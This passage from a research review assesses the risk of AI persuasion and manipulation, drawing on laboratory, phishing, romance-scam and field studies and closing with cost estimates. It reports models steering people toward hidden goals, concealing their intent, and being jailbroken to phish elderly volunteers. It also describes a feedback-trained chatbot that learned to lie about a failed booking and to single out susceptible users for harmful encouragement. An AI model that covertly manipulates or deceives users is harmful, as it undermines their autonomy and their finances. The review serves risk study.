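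Accuracy seems to have made little difference to persuasion. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with it, and how much participants felt their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). The *Science* study found that the most persuasive settings also tended to produce more errors. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

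The errors themselves probably didn't persuade people. In one arm of the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues told a large open model to make up information. It made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive than a model with the ordinary instruction. Lying therefore gives an operator no special advantage when true arguments are available. But an operator who wants someone to ruin themselves will usually have few true arguments for it, and relying on false ones would do little to reduce persuasiveness.

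It is debatable how much of this is manipulation. Someone who gives a long list of true and relevant facts is arguing honestly, even if the listener finds it overwhelming. But a person given dozens of claims in a quarter of an hour can't check most of them, and an operator could exploit that. Hackenburg and colleagues consider whether the AI's long, rapid messages left people less time to think of objections. Opinions formed that way usually fade sooner, yet the AI's effect lasted at least as well as the human persuaders'.

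### From opinions to actions

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured AI's effects on both opinions and actions in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Participants talked to an AI for about seven minutes about one of several real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. They could then sign the petition with their name and email address. The researchers counted only people who completed every step.

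In the first experiment, the AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points compared with a control group that had discussed a neutral subject. In the second, which used newer models and different strategies, it raised the share by 19.7 points. People in the first experiment also gave the petition's sponsor about 8 pence more of their bonus. The AI had a smaller effect on a task in which they could raise money by clicking repeatedly on the screen, and that effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out one petition about child poverty.

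The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Neither differs reliably from zero. But there were few comparisons, and the strategies in the second experiment all had fairly similar effects on signing, so the experiments could easily have missed a modest link.

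A more direct comparison of eight strategies supports the same conclusion. Arguing with facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, adding 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act added 21.2 points, and leading them from small commitments to larger ones added 20.6. A model that could mix all the strategies did best, adding 23.7. So the number of claims a model makes may be little help in understanding how an operator would get someone to act, even though it explains much of the effect on opinions.

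Opinions changed mainly among participants who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who already did. An operator who wants action might therefore do better to look for sympathisers than to convert opponents. The American threatcasting workshop imagined adversaries doing this by searching for people with existing grievances. But signing a petition takes a minute or two and carries almost no risk, so we can't infer from a 20-point effect on signatures how many sympathisers would commit a crime or give up their savings.

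### Fitting the message to the person

Evidence is mixed on whether knowing the target makes manipulation more effective. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found early evidence that it does. They had OpenAI's models write advertisements and political appeals for particular personalities or moral outlooks, such as an iPhone advertisement for an outgoing person. People generally preferred messages that matched their profile, though not for every trait.

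Most of these tests asked people how persuasive they found a message, and such ratings are easier to influence than behaviour. In one, people who scored one standard deviation higher on extraversion said they would pay $33 more for the iPhone in the extraverted advertisement. Matz and colleagues then ran a stricter test in which each of 320 people saw only one version of each message. Participants still rated matching messages as more effective, but the match had no significant effect on what they would pay or donate.

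*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person. In half the conditions, the opponent knew the participant's age, sex, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that participants would agree with it more strongly after the debate were 81% higher than with a human opponent who lacked them. Without the details, GPT-4's persuasiveness did not differ significantly from a person's. Human debaters gained no detectable advantage from having the details.

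In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation added much less, 0.43 points on average, or about a twentieth of the average effect. They tried giving models a participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and training models on opinions together with nine pieces of demographic and political information. No method added more than one point. The study was far larger than the others, so its estimate is much more precise.

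These results may conflict less than they seem to. GPT-4 wrote only one or two sentences at each stage of the debates, so it had room for few arguments, and personal details could help it choose them. In the *Science* study, models could make many arguments and respond to whatever the participant said, which is already a form of tailoring. If making many claims works partly because one of them happens to suit the listener, a profile adds little when the model can make them all.

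On this reading, tailoring should help most with short messages, and work on charity appeals offers limited support for that. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed about 1,300 people short social media posts for cancer charities and let them divide a 10-cent bonus. Some posts matched the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, some were generic, and others were written for a very different sort of person. Matching helped in the second of their two experiments, and mismatched posts did worse in the first, so an operator with a wrong profile might do worse than one with none. Other recent work hasn't settled whether tailoring helps. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) calls the findings conflicting, and *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) contrasts the positive results with large studies that found little benefit.

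These experiments also leave out much of what makes a targeted attack dangerous. Knowing that someone is 54 and conservative is very different from knowing that their husband died in March or that they approve payments over £50,000. Personal knowledge can also help an operator choose a victim and get them to answer. It could therefore raise two terms in the damage formula, reach and damage per success, even if it hardly changed the effect of each conversation. The experiments can't measure this because the researchers recruited everyone in advance and paid them to take part. The small effect in the *Science* study is good evidence that demographic profiles don't make political chatbots irresistible, but it is weak evidence about blackmail, fraud or the grooming of a particular person.

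### Telling people that AI wrote it

Several laws and bills require labels on AI-generated content, partly in the hope that people will be more careful with it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether labels have this effect on 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Each person read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

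Support for the policies rose by 9.74 points on average, and the label made no significant difference. The AI label changed the effect by 0.11 points compared with no label (plausible range −1.73 to +1.96). Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain the result. But older people responded less to the message when the label named an AI than when it named a human expert.

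The average shift of 9.74 points is less certain than the comparison between labels, because the study had no control group that read nothing. Some people may have changed their answers only because the researchers asked them the same question twice. Gallegos and colleagues also chose subjects on which few people had firm views and labelled the AI an expert, which may have made it sound more trustworthy.

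Disclosure can cover a chatbot's intentions as well as its authorship of a message. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's intention to persuade makes it less persuasive. This could help with legitimate campaigns, which have to follow disclosure rules. It would help less against criminals, who won't disclose their intentions, unless a platform can recognise the attempt and warn the target.

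### Paid attention and small stakes

As in the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the design ensured that the AI reached almost every participant, because nearly all of them had signed up through online survey sites and were paid for their time. People in the *Science* study could leave after two exchanges and keep their fee, but they stayed for seven on average, so the conversations held their interest, though they had already set time aside for a study. Simon argues that persuading people is the "easy" part and that getting their attention is much harder. Hackenburg and colleagues make a similar point, and add that people who would never volunteer for such a conversation might respond differently.

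The people in these chats were also strangers to whoever was trying to persuade them, and most of the effects were measured after a single conversation of less than 15 minutes. A romance fraudster or an extremist recruiter may spend months building trust first. Repeated conversations could strengthen an effect or renew it as it fades, but people could also tire of them or grow suspicious. One field experiment has since tested repeated exposure over eight weeks.

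Participants in these studies also risked only a small bonus or an unwanted email from a charity, and many of the causes were good. People may be easily persuaded about student athletes because being wrong does them no harm, and become much more careful when their savings are at risk. Other experimenters have therefore designed tests in which people lose something if they comply.

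## Experiments in which the target is deceived or loses by complying

Researchers use safe substitutes for serious losses, such as a small prize that people lose if they believe a lie, or a phishing link that leads to a harmless page. In the largest project of this kind, nine studies by Akbulut and colleagues, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro steered people towards a goal they didn't know about.

### Hidden goals in policy, finance and health

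The 10,101 participants lived in the UK, the United States and India, and each took part in a study on public policy, finance or health. About a third only read information cards. The rest talked to the model, which had a hidden goal and either was instructed to use manipulative cues (explicit steering) or was given the goal alone (non-explicit steering).

Each study included a decision about a small bonus. In the policy studies, the model argued for or against a measure such as police use of live facial recognition, and participants could then give some of a £3 bonus (or a similar sum in local currency) to a campaign group. In the finance studies, participants divided an imaginary £1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, then chose whether to stake a £1 bonus on that mix. In the health studies, they chose between a stronger supplement with more drawbacks and a milder one, and could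 spend some of their bonus on a trial supply. The campaign groups, funds and supplements did not exist, and the researchers told participants this afterwards.

The figures below are calculated from the published counts. Those for changing sides cover only people who initially opposed what the model or the cards were promoting.

| Outcome | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Cards only |
|---|---|---|---|
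| Policy: changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: gave bonus money | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: changed preferred fund | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: changed preferred supplement | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: spent bonus money | 11% | 10% | 10% |

The model influenced participants much more on finance than on health, and only in finance did it have a significant effect on how much money they staked. Even there, participants staked their bonus on whatever mix they had chosen, including one that ignored the model's advice. The amounts staked therefore measure how confident people felt after the conversation, and only indirectly whether they followed its advice.

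The weak results for health may be due more to the cards used for comparison than to people's caution about their bodies. The health cards looked like reviews from a focus group, and they changed more minds than the cards in the other domains did. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, and the researchers think its built-in safeguards may be the reason.

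Results from India differed significantly from those in the UK or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. For example, Indian participants were more willing to commit money in the policy and health studies. But these comparisons pooled people who talked to the AI with people who read cards, so the differences may reflect greater general willingness to commit rather than greater susceptibility to AI.

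The researchers also measured how often the model used eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and hostility towards an outside group. A second language model searched the policy conversations for these cues and found at least one in 30.3% of responses under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Yet the two kinds of steering had almost the same effect on policy opinions, petitions and donations. Across all three domains, explicit steering did significantly better in only three of 12 comparisons.

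One reason the number of cues didn't predict success is that the count combined cues associated with opposite results. People were less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned another group or sowed doubt about other sources of information. The model may have appealed to fear or guilt when people were already resisting, though, so the correlations don't show that these appeals backfire.

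The count is also rough, because the second model agreed with experts on about 95% of clear examples but with human raters on only 57% of a harder set.

These studies are better evidence of covert steering than of harm, because the model promoted one of two funds or one of two supplements at random. A person who moved towards the steady fund on its advice may have made a sensible choice.

### Harmful advice and false answers

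A test of harm needs options that are clearly bad. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 participants imaginary problems about purchases, such as choosing a weight-loss medication, or emotional difficulties, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful options included buying a product with the marks of an online scam, buying a cheap product that required an expensive subscription, and coping by blaming oneself.

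Participants rated the options before and after talking to GPT-4o for at least ten turns. GPT-4o tried to help some of them and secretly promoted one of the harmful options to others. In one version of the second condition, it also had a list of established psychological tactics.

In the emotional problems, people moved to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases after talking to the manipulative model, compared with 12.8% after talking to the neutral one. For the financial problems, the paper gives inconsistent figures, with 62.3% against 35.8% in the abstract and 61.4% against 28.3% in the results section. The manipulative model therefore raised the financial rate by either 27 or 33 percentage points, both of which are large effects.

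The list of tactics hardly changed these rates. In the financial problems, it seems to have made the manipulation easier to spot. When the model had the list, 28.9% of participants mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13.2% when it did not. As in the DeepMind studies, giving the model a hidden goal mattered more than telling it how to manipulate. An operator may therefore need little psychological expertise, because a general-purpose model can supply the arguments.

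Participants had nothing to lose by their choices, however. They were advising an imaginary shopper about unbranded products, and someone spending their own money might have looked for reviews or asked a friend. The researchers also rightly excluded people with reported physical or mental health conditions, to protect them, but this removed some of the people a real attacker would most want to find.

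In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 888 people to take a quiz and 354 to try to influence their answers. Quiz takers earned more for correct answers. Human persuaders earned more when quiz takers chose the answer the researchers had assigned, whether it was true or false. In other conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the persuader. Each quiz had ten questions with two possible answers each, and quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful.

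| Persuader | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the truth | Correct answers when the persuader argued for a falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (quiz taken alone) | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

When Claude argued for false answers on a quiz, it lowered people's accuracy by about 15 percentage points, nearly twice as much as human persuaders who did the same, and reduced their earnings. These people chose the false answer 45.7% of the time, compared with an error rate of about 30% among people who took the quiz alone. In a follow-up with different questions, the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 lowered accuracy by 17.5 points.

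Claude's chats were about five times as long as the human persuaders', and Claude used more words of extreme certainty, such as "completely". Liu and colleagues found that this certainty statistically accounted for a small part of Claude's advantage. DeepSeek used such words even more often but was less persuasive overall.

Claude's advantage also wore off. Its compliance rate started about 13 points above the human persuaders' and fell by about one point with each question, mainly because people grew more resistant when it argued for false answers. After quiz takers had remained at least 80% confident in a right answer despite Claude's arguments, they complied with it 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. The same experience with a human persuader made no significant difference.

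People who caught the AI in a falsehood seem to have trusted it less afterwards. A long fraud gives its victim many chances to catch one. But the quiz asked about facts that some people already knew, whereas the victim of an invented investment scheme may have no independent knowledge to check it against.

### Steering shoppers

Companies could use the same abilities to sell things. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro of Princeton University asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a Kindle book, which they could keep. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books near the top. Others talked to one of five leading models.

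| How participants met the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, ranked near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, shown first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

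The last column gives the share of books named as promoted that were in fact sponsored, averaged over all participants. Participants who noticed no bias were counted as zero, and they account for most of the low scores. When the chatbot promoted books without hiding its intent, only 22.3% of participants reported any bias, but those who did usually identified the sponsored books correctly.

The position of a book on the screen made little difference, so the persuasion came from what the chatbot wrote. Warnings and labels did not significantly reduce the effect, but it fell by about 20 points when the models had to hide their intent. A fraudster would face the same trade-off between concealment and persuasion, and it would probably be worse, because a victim who notices a fraud will usually stop, whereas a shopper may still buy a book after noticing the sales pitch.

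This experiment involved little harm. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so on average they were no worse than the others. Participants could exchange their book for $1, and between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant difference between groups. After the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, that share fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups where the chatbot had promoted them. Most people who had kept their book were still content with it. Persuading someone to choose one decent novel over another is probably much easier than persuading them to move from a safe savings account to a fraudulent one.

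### Trials that imitate fraud

Phishing emails try to trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away information such as passwords. Researchers can imitate them fairly safely by sending a link that leads to a survey or an explanation, then counting the clicks.

In 2023, phishing emails that people designed using rules about cognitive biases still got more clicks than emails written by GPT-4. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) reports a test on 112 people in which the human-designed emails got clicks from 69% to 79% of recipients, the GPT-4 emails from 30% to 44%, and generic phishing emails from 19% to 28%.

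A year later, AI matched human experts in a similar trial. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) divided 101 people into four groups. Of those who received an ordinary phishing email, 12% clicked. The rate was 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails that an AI system researched and wrote by itself, and 56% when a person helped the AI. Each group had only about 25 people, so a measured rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 73%.

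The experts and the AI also had different tasks. The experts wrote one email for their whole group, offering a research collaboration that would suit most students and academics. The AI looked up each person online and wrote an individual email, and what it found was accurate and useful in 88% of cases. The trial therefore supports the idea that AI can tailor messages with little human labour, but it doesn't show that AI writes better than an expert who has studied the same victim.

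The click rates were probably higher than a criminal could expect. Participants came largely from universities and had signed up to receive targeted marketing emails. They learned only afterwards that the emails imitated phishing and that the researchers had recorded their clicks. An ethics board reviewed the plan before the experiment began.

*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers from two organisations in California. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked on a link. The researchers sent 268 emails, so about one in 22 succeeded. Both rates are far below the 54% in the earlier trial, but the emails and recipients were so different that the gap doesn't show whether older people are more careful. The volunteers knew they had joined a study about emails, and receiving several messages within a few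 days may have made them suspicious. The researchers sent no human-written emails for comparison, so we can't tell how much AI contributed.

People who clicked went straight to a page explaining the study. One of them, a retired physician aged 85, said in an interview that a real phishing scam had recently almost succeeded, but the bank had declined the transaction. A click is only one step towards a loss, which other people or systems can still prevent.

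Romance scams take much longer, because the criminal first builds an emotional relationship and then steers the victim into a fraudulent investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) imitated the trust-building phase. Twenty-two people exchanged messages for a week with two partners, without knowing that one was an AI. On the seventh day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of them (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). Participants also reported significantly more trust in the AI.

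The AI replied attentively and kept conversations going, and participants sent it between 70% and 80% of their messages. One participant called the exchange "almost addictive". Some briefly suspected that they were talking to an AI, but nearly all of them dismissed the thought. The conversations had contained clues, since 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified the AI after learning that one of their partners had been one.

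There are several reasons to be cautious about the comparison:

- The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, whereas professional scammers have months of practice and may face violence if they miss their targets.
- The AI recommended a productivity app and the humans recommended a puzzle app, so some people may simply have preferred one app to the other.
- The researchers asked participants to talk to each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, while a real operator has to earn every reply.
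- Ten of the 32 people who started the main study withdrew, which the researchers attribute to lack of time or interest.

The trial also stops before the stage when victims lose money. Insiders from scam operations told Gressel and colleagues that senior staff normally take over at that stage, because it requires improvisation and a mistake could waste weeks of work. AI might therefore greatly increase the number of trusting victims but be unable to complete the theft.

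An ethics board approved the deception on condition that the researchers kept the risks low. They limited the chats to platonic text messages, watched for signs of distress, told everyone the truth at the end and did not publish the AI system's code. They report no adverse events. Although the only request in the trial involved an app, one participant may still have felt the loss of a friend, saying afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real."

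### Systems trained to steer people

The AI in these experiments relied on general conversational ability. An operator could also train a system on how people respond. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan demonstrated an early version of this in 2020, without using language. They trained a neural network to imitate people's choices in simple computer tasks, then trained a second system to steer that network towards particular choices. The second system could also steer real people towards those choices.

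Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that chatbots could learn to manipulate without being asked. They repeatedly trained a small Llama model to earn approval from users simulated by other language models. The chatbot learned to claim that a travel booking had succeeded when it had failed. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use or violence if the simulated user would reward that answer.

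Then the researchers made only 2% of the simulated users in the therapy conversations susceptible. The chatbot learned to recognise them and gave them harmful encouragement, but still behaved properly with almost everyone else. An average over all users would barely show the problem. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, and attempts to correct them sometimes produced subtler manipulation.

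The simulation probably made susceptible users too easy to recognise, because the researchers had a model write hints of gullibility or dependence into their backgrounds. Real people give weaker and more confusing signals. The finding still matters because an operator could use the same kind of training in a deliberate attack.

Later work has trained models more directly to persuade. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) built practice environments from records of people persuading one another. Even small models became significantly more persuasive in those environments after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The strongest test on real people remains the *Science* study by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which automated selection of replies added only about three points to a small model's effect, much less than the simulations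 might suggest.

*When AI Persuades* (2026) examines attacks on people who use AI to help them make decisions. The attacker changes the AI's explanations but not its predictions, so that users trust a prediction even when it is wrong. This could matter for a company or a government office, where an employee may have to approve a recommendation without time to check it.

### From a dollar to a life's savings

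Participants seem to have been harder to influence when a decision involved real money. In the DeepMind finance studies, explicit steering increased the share of people who changed their preferred fund by 30 percentage points, but the share who staked the small bonus by only 10. Salvi and colleagues chose $1 as the alternative to the book because almost everyone in a pilot took the cash when it was $2. Changing a preference and staking money are different kinds of decision, so we can't extrapolate from these results to a decision about $50,000. But they are a good reason not to assume that a success rate from an imaginary purchase would apply to somebody's savings.

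However, an operator doesn't need most people to comply. Suppose that one person in 1,000 would hand over everything they own after a well-chosen approach. A study of 233 people would have about a four-in-five chance of including no such person, while an operator who engaged a million people could ruin a thousand. Screening out vulnerable volunteers makes an experiment even less likely to include them. Even if an ethics board allowed researchers to try to ruin people in the laboratory, their failure would therefore be weak evidence about the worst cases.

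Large losses also often begin with small ones. In the scams that Gressel and colleagues describe, victims invest a little, see apparent profits and may even withdraw some money before the demands grow. Installing an app for a new friend resembles an early step in that process. We can't tell from the experiments how many people who take the first step would continue to the later ones. Some would become suspicious as the lies accumulated, like the quiz takers, but others might find it harder to stop because they had already paid so much.

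## Field tests and why effects shrink outside the laboratory

Few researchers have tested AI persuasion on people in their daily lives, and the two best-known studies seem to contradict each other. A chatbot that secretly argued with its users for eight weeks barely changed their opinions. But on a Reddit debating forum, AI accounts posing as people won over other members more often than almost any human did. An important difference is that the Reddit users had asked strangers to argue with them.

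### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, report a preregistered field experiment with 3,160 people. They randomly assigned each person to one of three arms:

- a custom-built chatbot that argued against the person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without revealing its aim;
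- an unmodified chatbot;
- an unmodified chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread, so it can be used to compare results from different scales. On a question with two possible answers, the two effects equal 1 and 21 percentage points.

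If the three arms were about equal in size, each had roughly 1,050 people, and a simple comparison of two arms would have a margin of error of about ±0.09 standard deviations. The true covert effect could then be zero, or up to a third of the effect of the open conversation. This uncertainty matters for elections because a shift of one point among all users of a popular assistant could decide a close vote.

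The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade because it depended on its users to bring up economic policy. People mostly ask chatbots for help with things like emails and recipes, and many can go for weeks without mentioning the subject. If the chatbot had kept steering conversations towards it, the persuasion would no longer have been covert. Even when the policy came up, the chatbot had to fit its case into an answer to another question, which left less room for the long lists of claims that seem to work in the laboratory. If each covert exchange had been as persuasive as the open conversation, the average result would mean that only about one user in ten had such an exchange. More likely, a larger number of users had less persuasive exchanges, and some of the effect faded before the final survey.

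Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This argument is strong when a company or government secretly biases a general-purpose assistant on one issue, but weaker for subjects that users raise every day, such as health or marriage.

The experiment also provides little evidence about attacks on individuals. Nobody cut the participants off from their friends, encouraged them to depend emotionally on the chatbot, or chose them because they were lonely or in debt. A romance fraudster does all of this, starts the conversation and decides what it is about. The experiment measured an opinion about policy, and an average shift of one point could easily hide large changes in a few people.

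Hidden influence can be far stronger when the target's work repeatedly raises the relevant question. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect, analyse data with an AI agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. At each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The specialists didn't know this, and chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's talking points to justify their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

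The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller direct effect, 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The specialists had reason to listen, because the agent was helping them with a task they had to finish. But they risked little by agreeing, since both options were reasonable and the agent argued honestly for its side, so the trial doesn't show that specialists would accept a plainly bad option. An operator who had corrupted a company's AI tools might not need them to, because a series of defensible choices can still lead to the outcome the operator wants.

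### The Reddit experiment

*How Far Did They Go?* (2026) describes how University of Zurich researchers ran undisclosed AI accounts on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView between November 2024 and March 2025. Users there post an opinion for others to argue against, and can award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view or seriously challenges it. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the AI accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, about one for every 13 comments.

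PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* reports that the AI was three to six times more persuasive than the forum's human members. Linch (2026) places the AI accounts at the 98th percentile of the forum's users in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought.

A delta is better evidence than a survey rating, because members award it publicly and without payment. But it can mean that a comment made someone think harder without changing their mind, and it doesn't show whether they still agreed a month later. The comparison group was also whoever else happened to comment, and many of them may have put in little effort.

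The accounts used false personas, including what Linch lists as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Readers can't easily challenge invented experience of this kind, so the results may reflect sympathy or respect for the supposed author as well as the quality of the arguments.

The forum's moderators and users found out about the experiment after it had ended, and the researchers then abandoned publication. Critics objected that nobody had consented, that the accounts had used false identities, and that the researchers had profiled people's demographics. The moderators also said that the researchers had started personalising their messages without a further ethical review, and they asked the university to prevent publication. They pointed out that OpenAI had studied the same question with a simulated version of the forum. According to The Decoder,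 the researchers admitted breaking the forum's rules but argued that the subject's importance justified it.

The university's ethics committee had warned that the experiment would be "exceptionally challenging" and advised telling participants as much as possible, according to iAfrica. The university stood by its approval but gave the principal investigator a warning, as Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported. Reddit banned the accounts, and the draft paper was taken down.

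Linch considers the experiment unethical but, partly for that reason, more realistic than laboratory work. An attacker will lie about who they are and won't ask for consent, which ethics boards normally don't allow researchers to do. The forum was also realistic because the AI's comments had to compete with other people's. But its members had written down what they believed and asked for counterarguments, so the AI never had to win their attention. The experiment shows that AI can persuade real people under false pretences when they already want to listen, which is compatible with the weak result from the eight-week experiment.

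### Where the effect is lost

Getting people's attention is the largest obstacle for which there are good figures. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, several campaigns used AI agents to text voters. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, a Democratic firm, told CBS News, in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, that the firm had sent over 3 million texts, which led to over 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2%. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, had about 400 conversations from 23,000 texts, or 1.7%.

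Rand, a co-author of the *Nature* study, also thinks it is hard to get people to engage, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). Disclosure may make it harder. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the United States and the UK to imagine a campaign contacting them, and reports one penalty for using AI and another for trying to persuade. A criminal who poses as a friend can avoid both penalties by hiding the use of AI and the intent to persuade.

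Keeping people's attention is easier once they have replied. Santalucia said 10% to 20% of those who answer stay for at least an hour, far longer than the laboratory conversations. On Vector's figures, that would be 3,500 to 7,000 people, or one or two for every 1,000 texts. After half an hour or more, one woman who knew she was talking to a "digital assistant" told it about coming to terms with her parents' racism, which she said she had never told anyone before. A malicious operator could use such a disclosure to choose or pressure a victim. But these figures come from a firm that sells the service, and they don't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

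People who talk to a persuasive AI then go back to their families, the news and the other side's messages. Laboratory participants usually answer the final questions before this happens. In the American part of the *Nature* study, chatbots could move voters towards either candidate, so two campaigns using the same tool would partly cancel each other out. These competing influences are a much smaller obstacle when the target has nobody to consult, or when the operator has persuaded them to keep the relationship secret.

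The problem of attention gets worse because the effects of persuasion fade. Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of a conversation's effect is gone within months, so an operator who wants to renew it has to reach the same person again.

Finally, people have to act on their new opinion. According to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), Rand said that about one in ten Canadian and Polish participants and one in 25 Americans switched their voting intention after talking to the chatbot, but added that intentions are not votes. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures.

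The calculation below combines these figures to estimate roughly the combined effect of these obstacles. It applies the American laboratory results to Vector's conversations and assumes that switched intentions fade at the same rate as opinions.

| Stage | Number | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 3,000,000 | Vector Political |
| Conversations | 35,000 | Vector Political |
| Switched voting intentions | 1,400 | One in 25, from the American experiment |
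| Switches remaining after a month | About 470 | One third, from the same experiment |

This is about one lasting switch for every 6,400 texts, before allowing for rival campaigns or people who don't vote. The estimate could overstate the number of switches if the people who reply are mostly existing supporters, or understate it if an hour's conversation persuades more people than the six minutes typical in the experiment. In a small district, 470 votes could still decide a close race.

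### The price of a persuaded voter

An operator can make up for a low response rate by contacting more people, so the cost of each success also matters. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) therefore separated receiving a message from then accepting it. The study used two survey experiments to measure acceptance and a simulation to account for the difficulty of reaching people.

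PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* describes an experiment in which some participants watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for an immigration policy. Others discussed the policy with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which either posed as a human or identified itself as an AI. The researchers asked for participants' views immediately afterwards and again five weeks later.

Simon reports an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. At those prices, $1 million would persuade between 13,000 and 21,000 people with AI and 10,000 without it. The saving would be useful to a campaign but would hardly transform an election, and campaigns can still expand traditional methods more easily. The price of AI persuasion would also rise if the most receptive people answered first and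 the campaign then had to pursue everyone else.

Newer models may have reduced the cost of persuading each person. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, March 2026) reported two survey experiments with 19,145 people, in which models from four companies outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. Doubling the share of people a model persuades in conversation would halve the cost per person persuaded, but so would doubling the response rate. The response rate has far more room to improve when only one text in 100 leads to a conversation.

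A price that limits political persuasion may do little to limit theft. A campaign that pays $75 gets one vote, while a fraudster who paid $75 to reach a victim with $50,000 in savings could make nearly $50,000. Persuading someone to hand over their savings must be much harder than changing their view on immigration, but even if it cost a hundred times as much, the fraudster would keep most of the money.

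### The dispute over the gap

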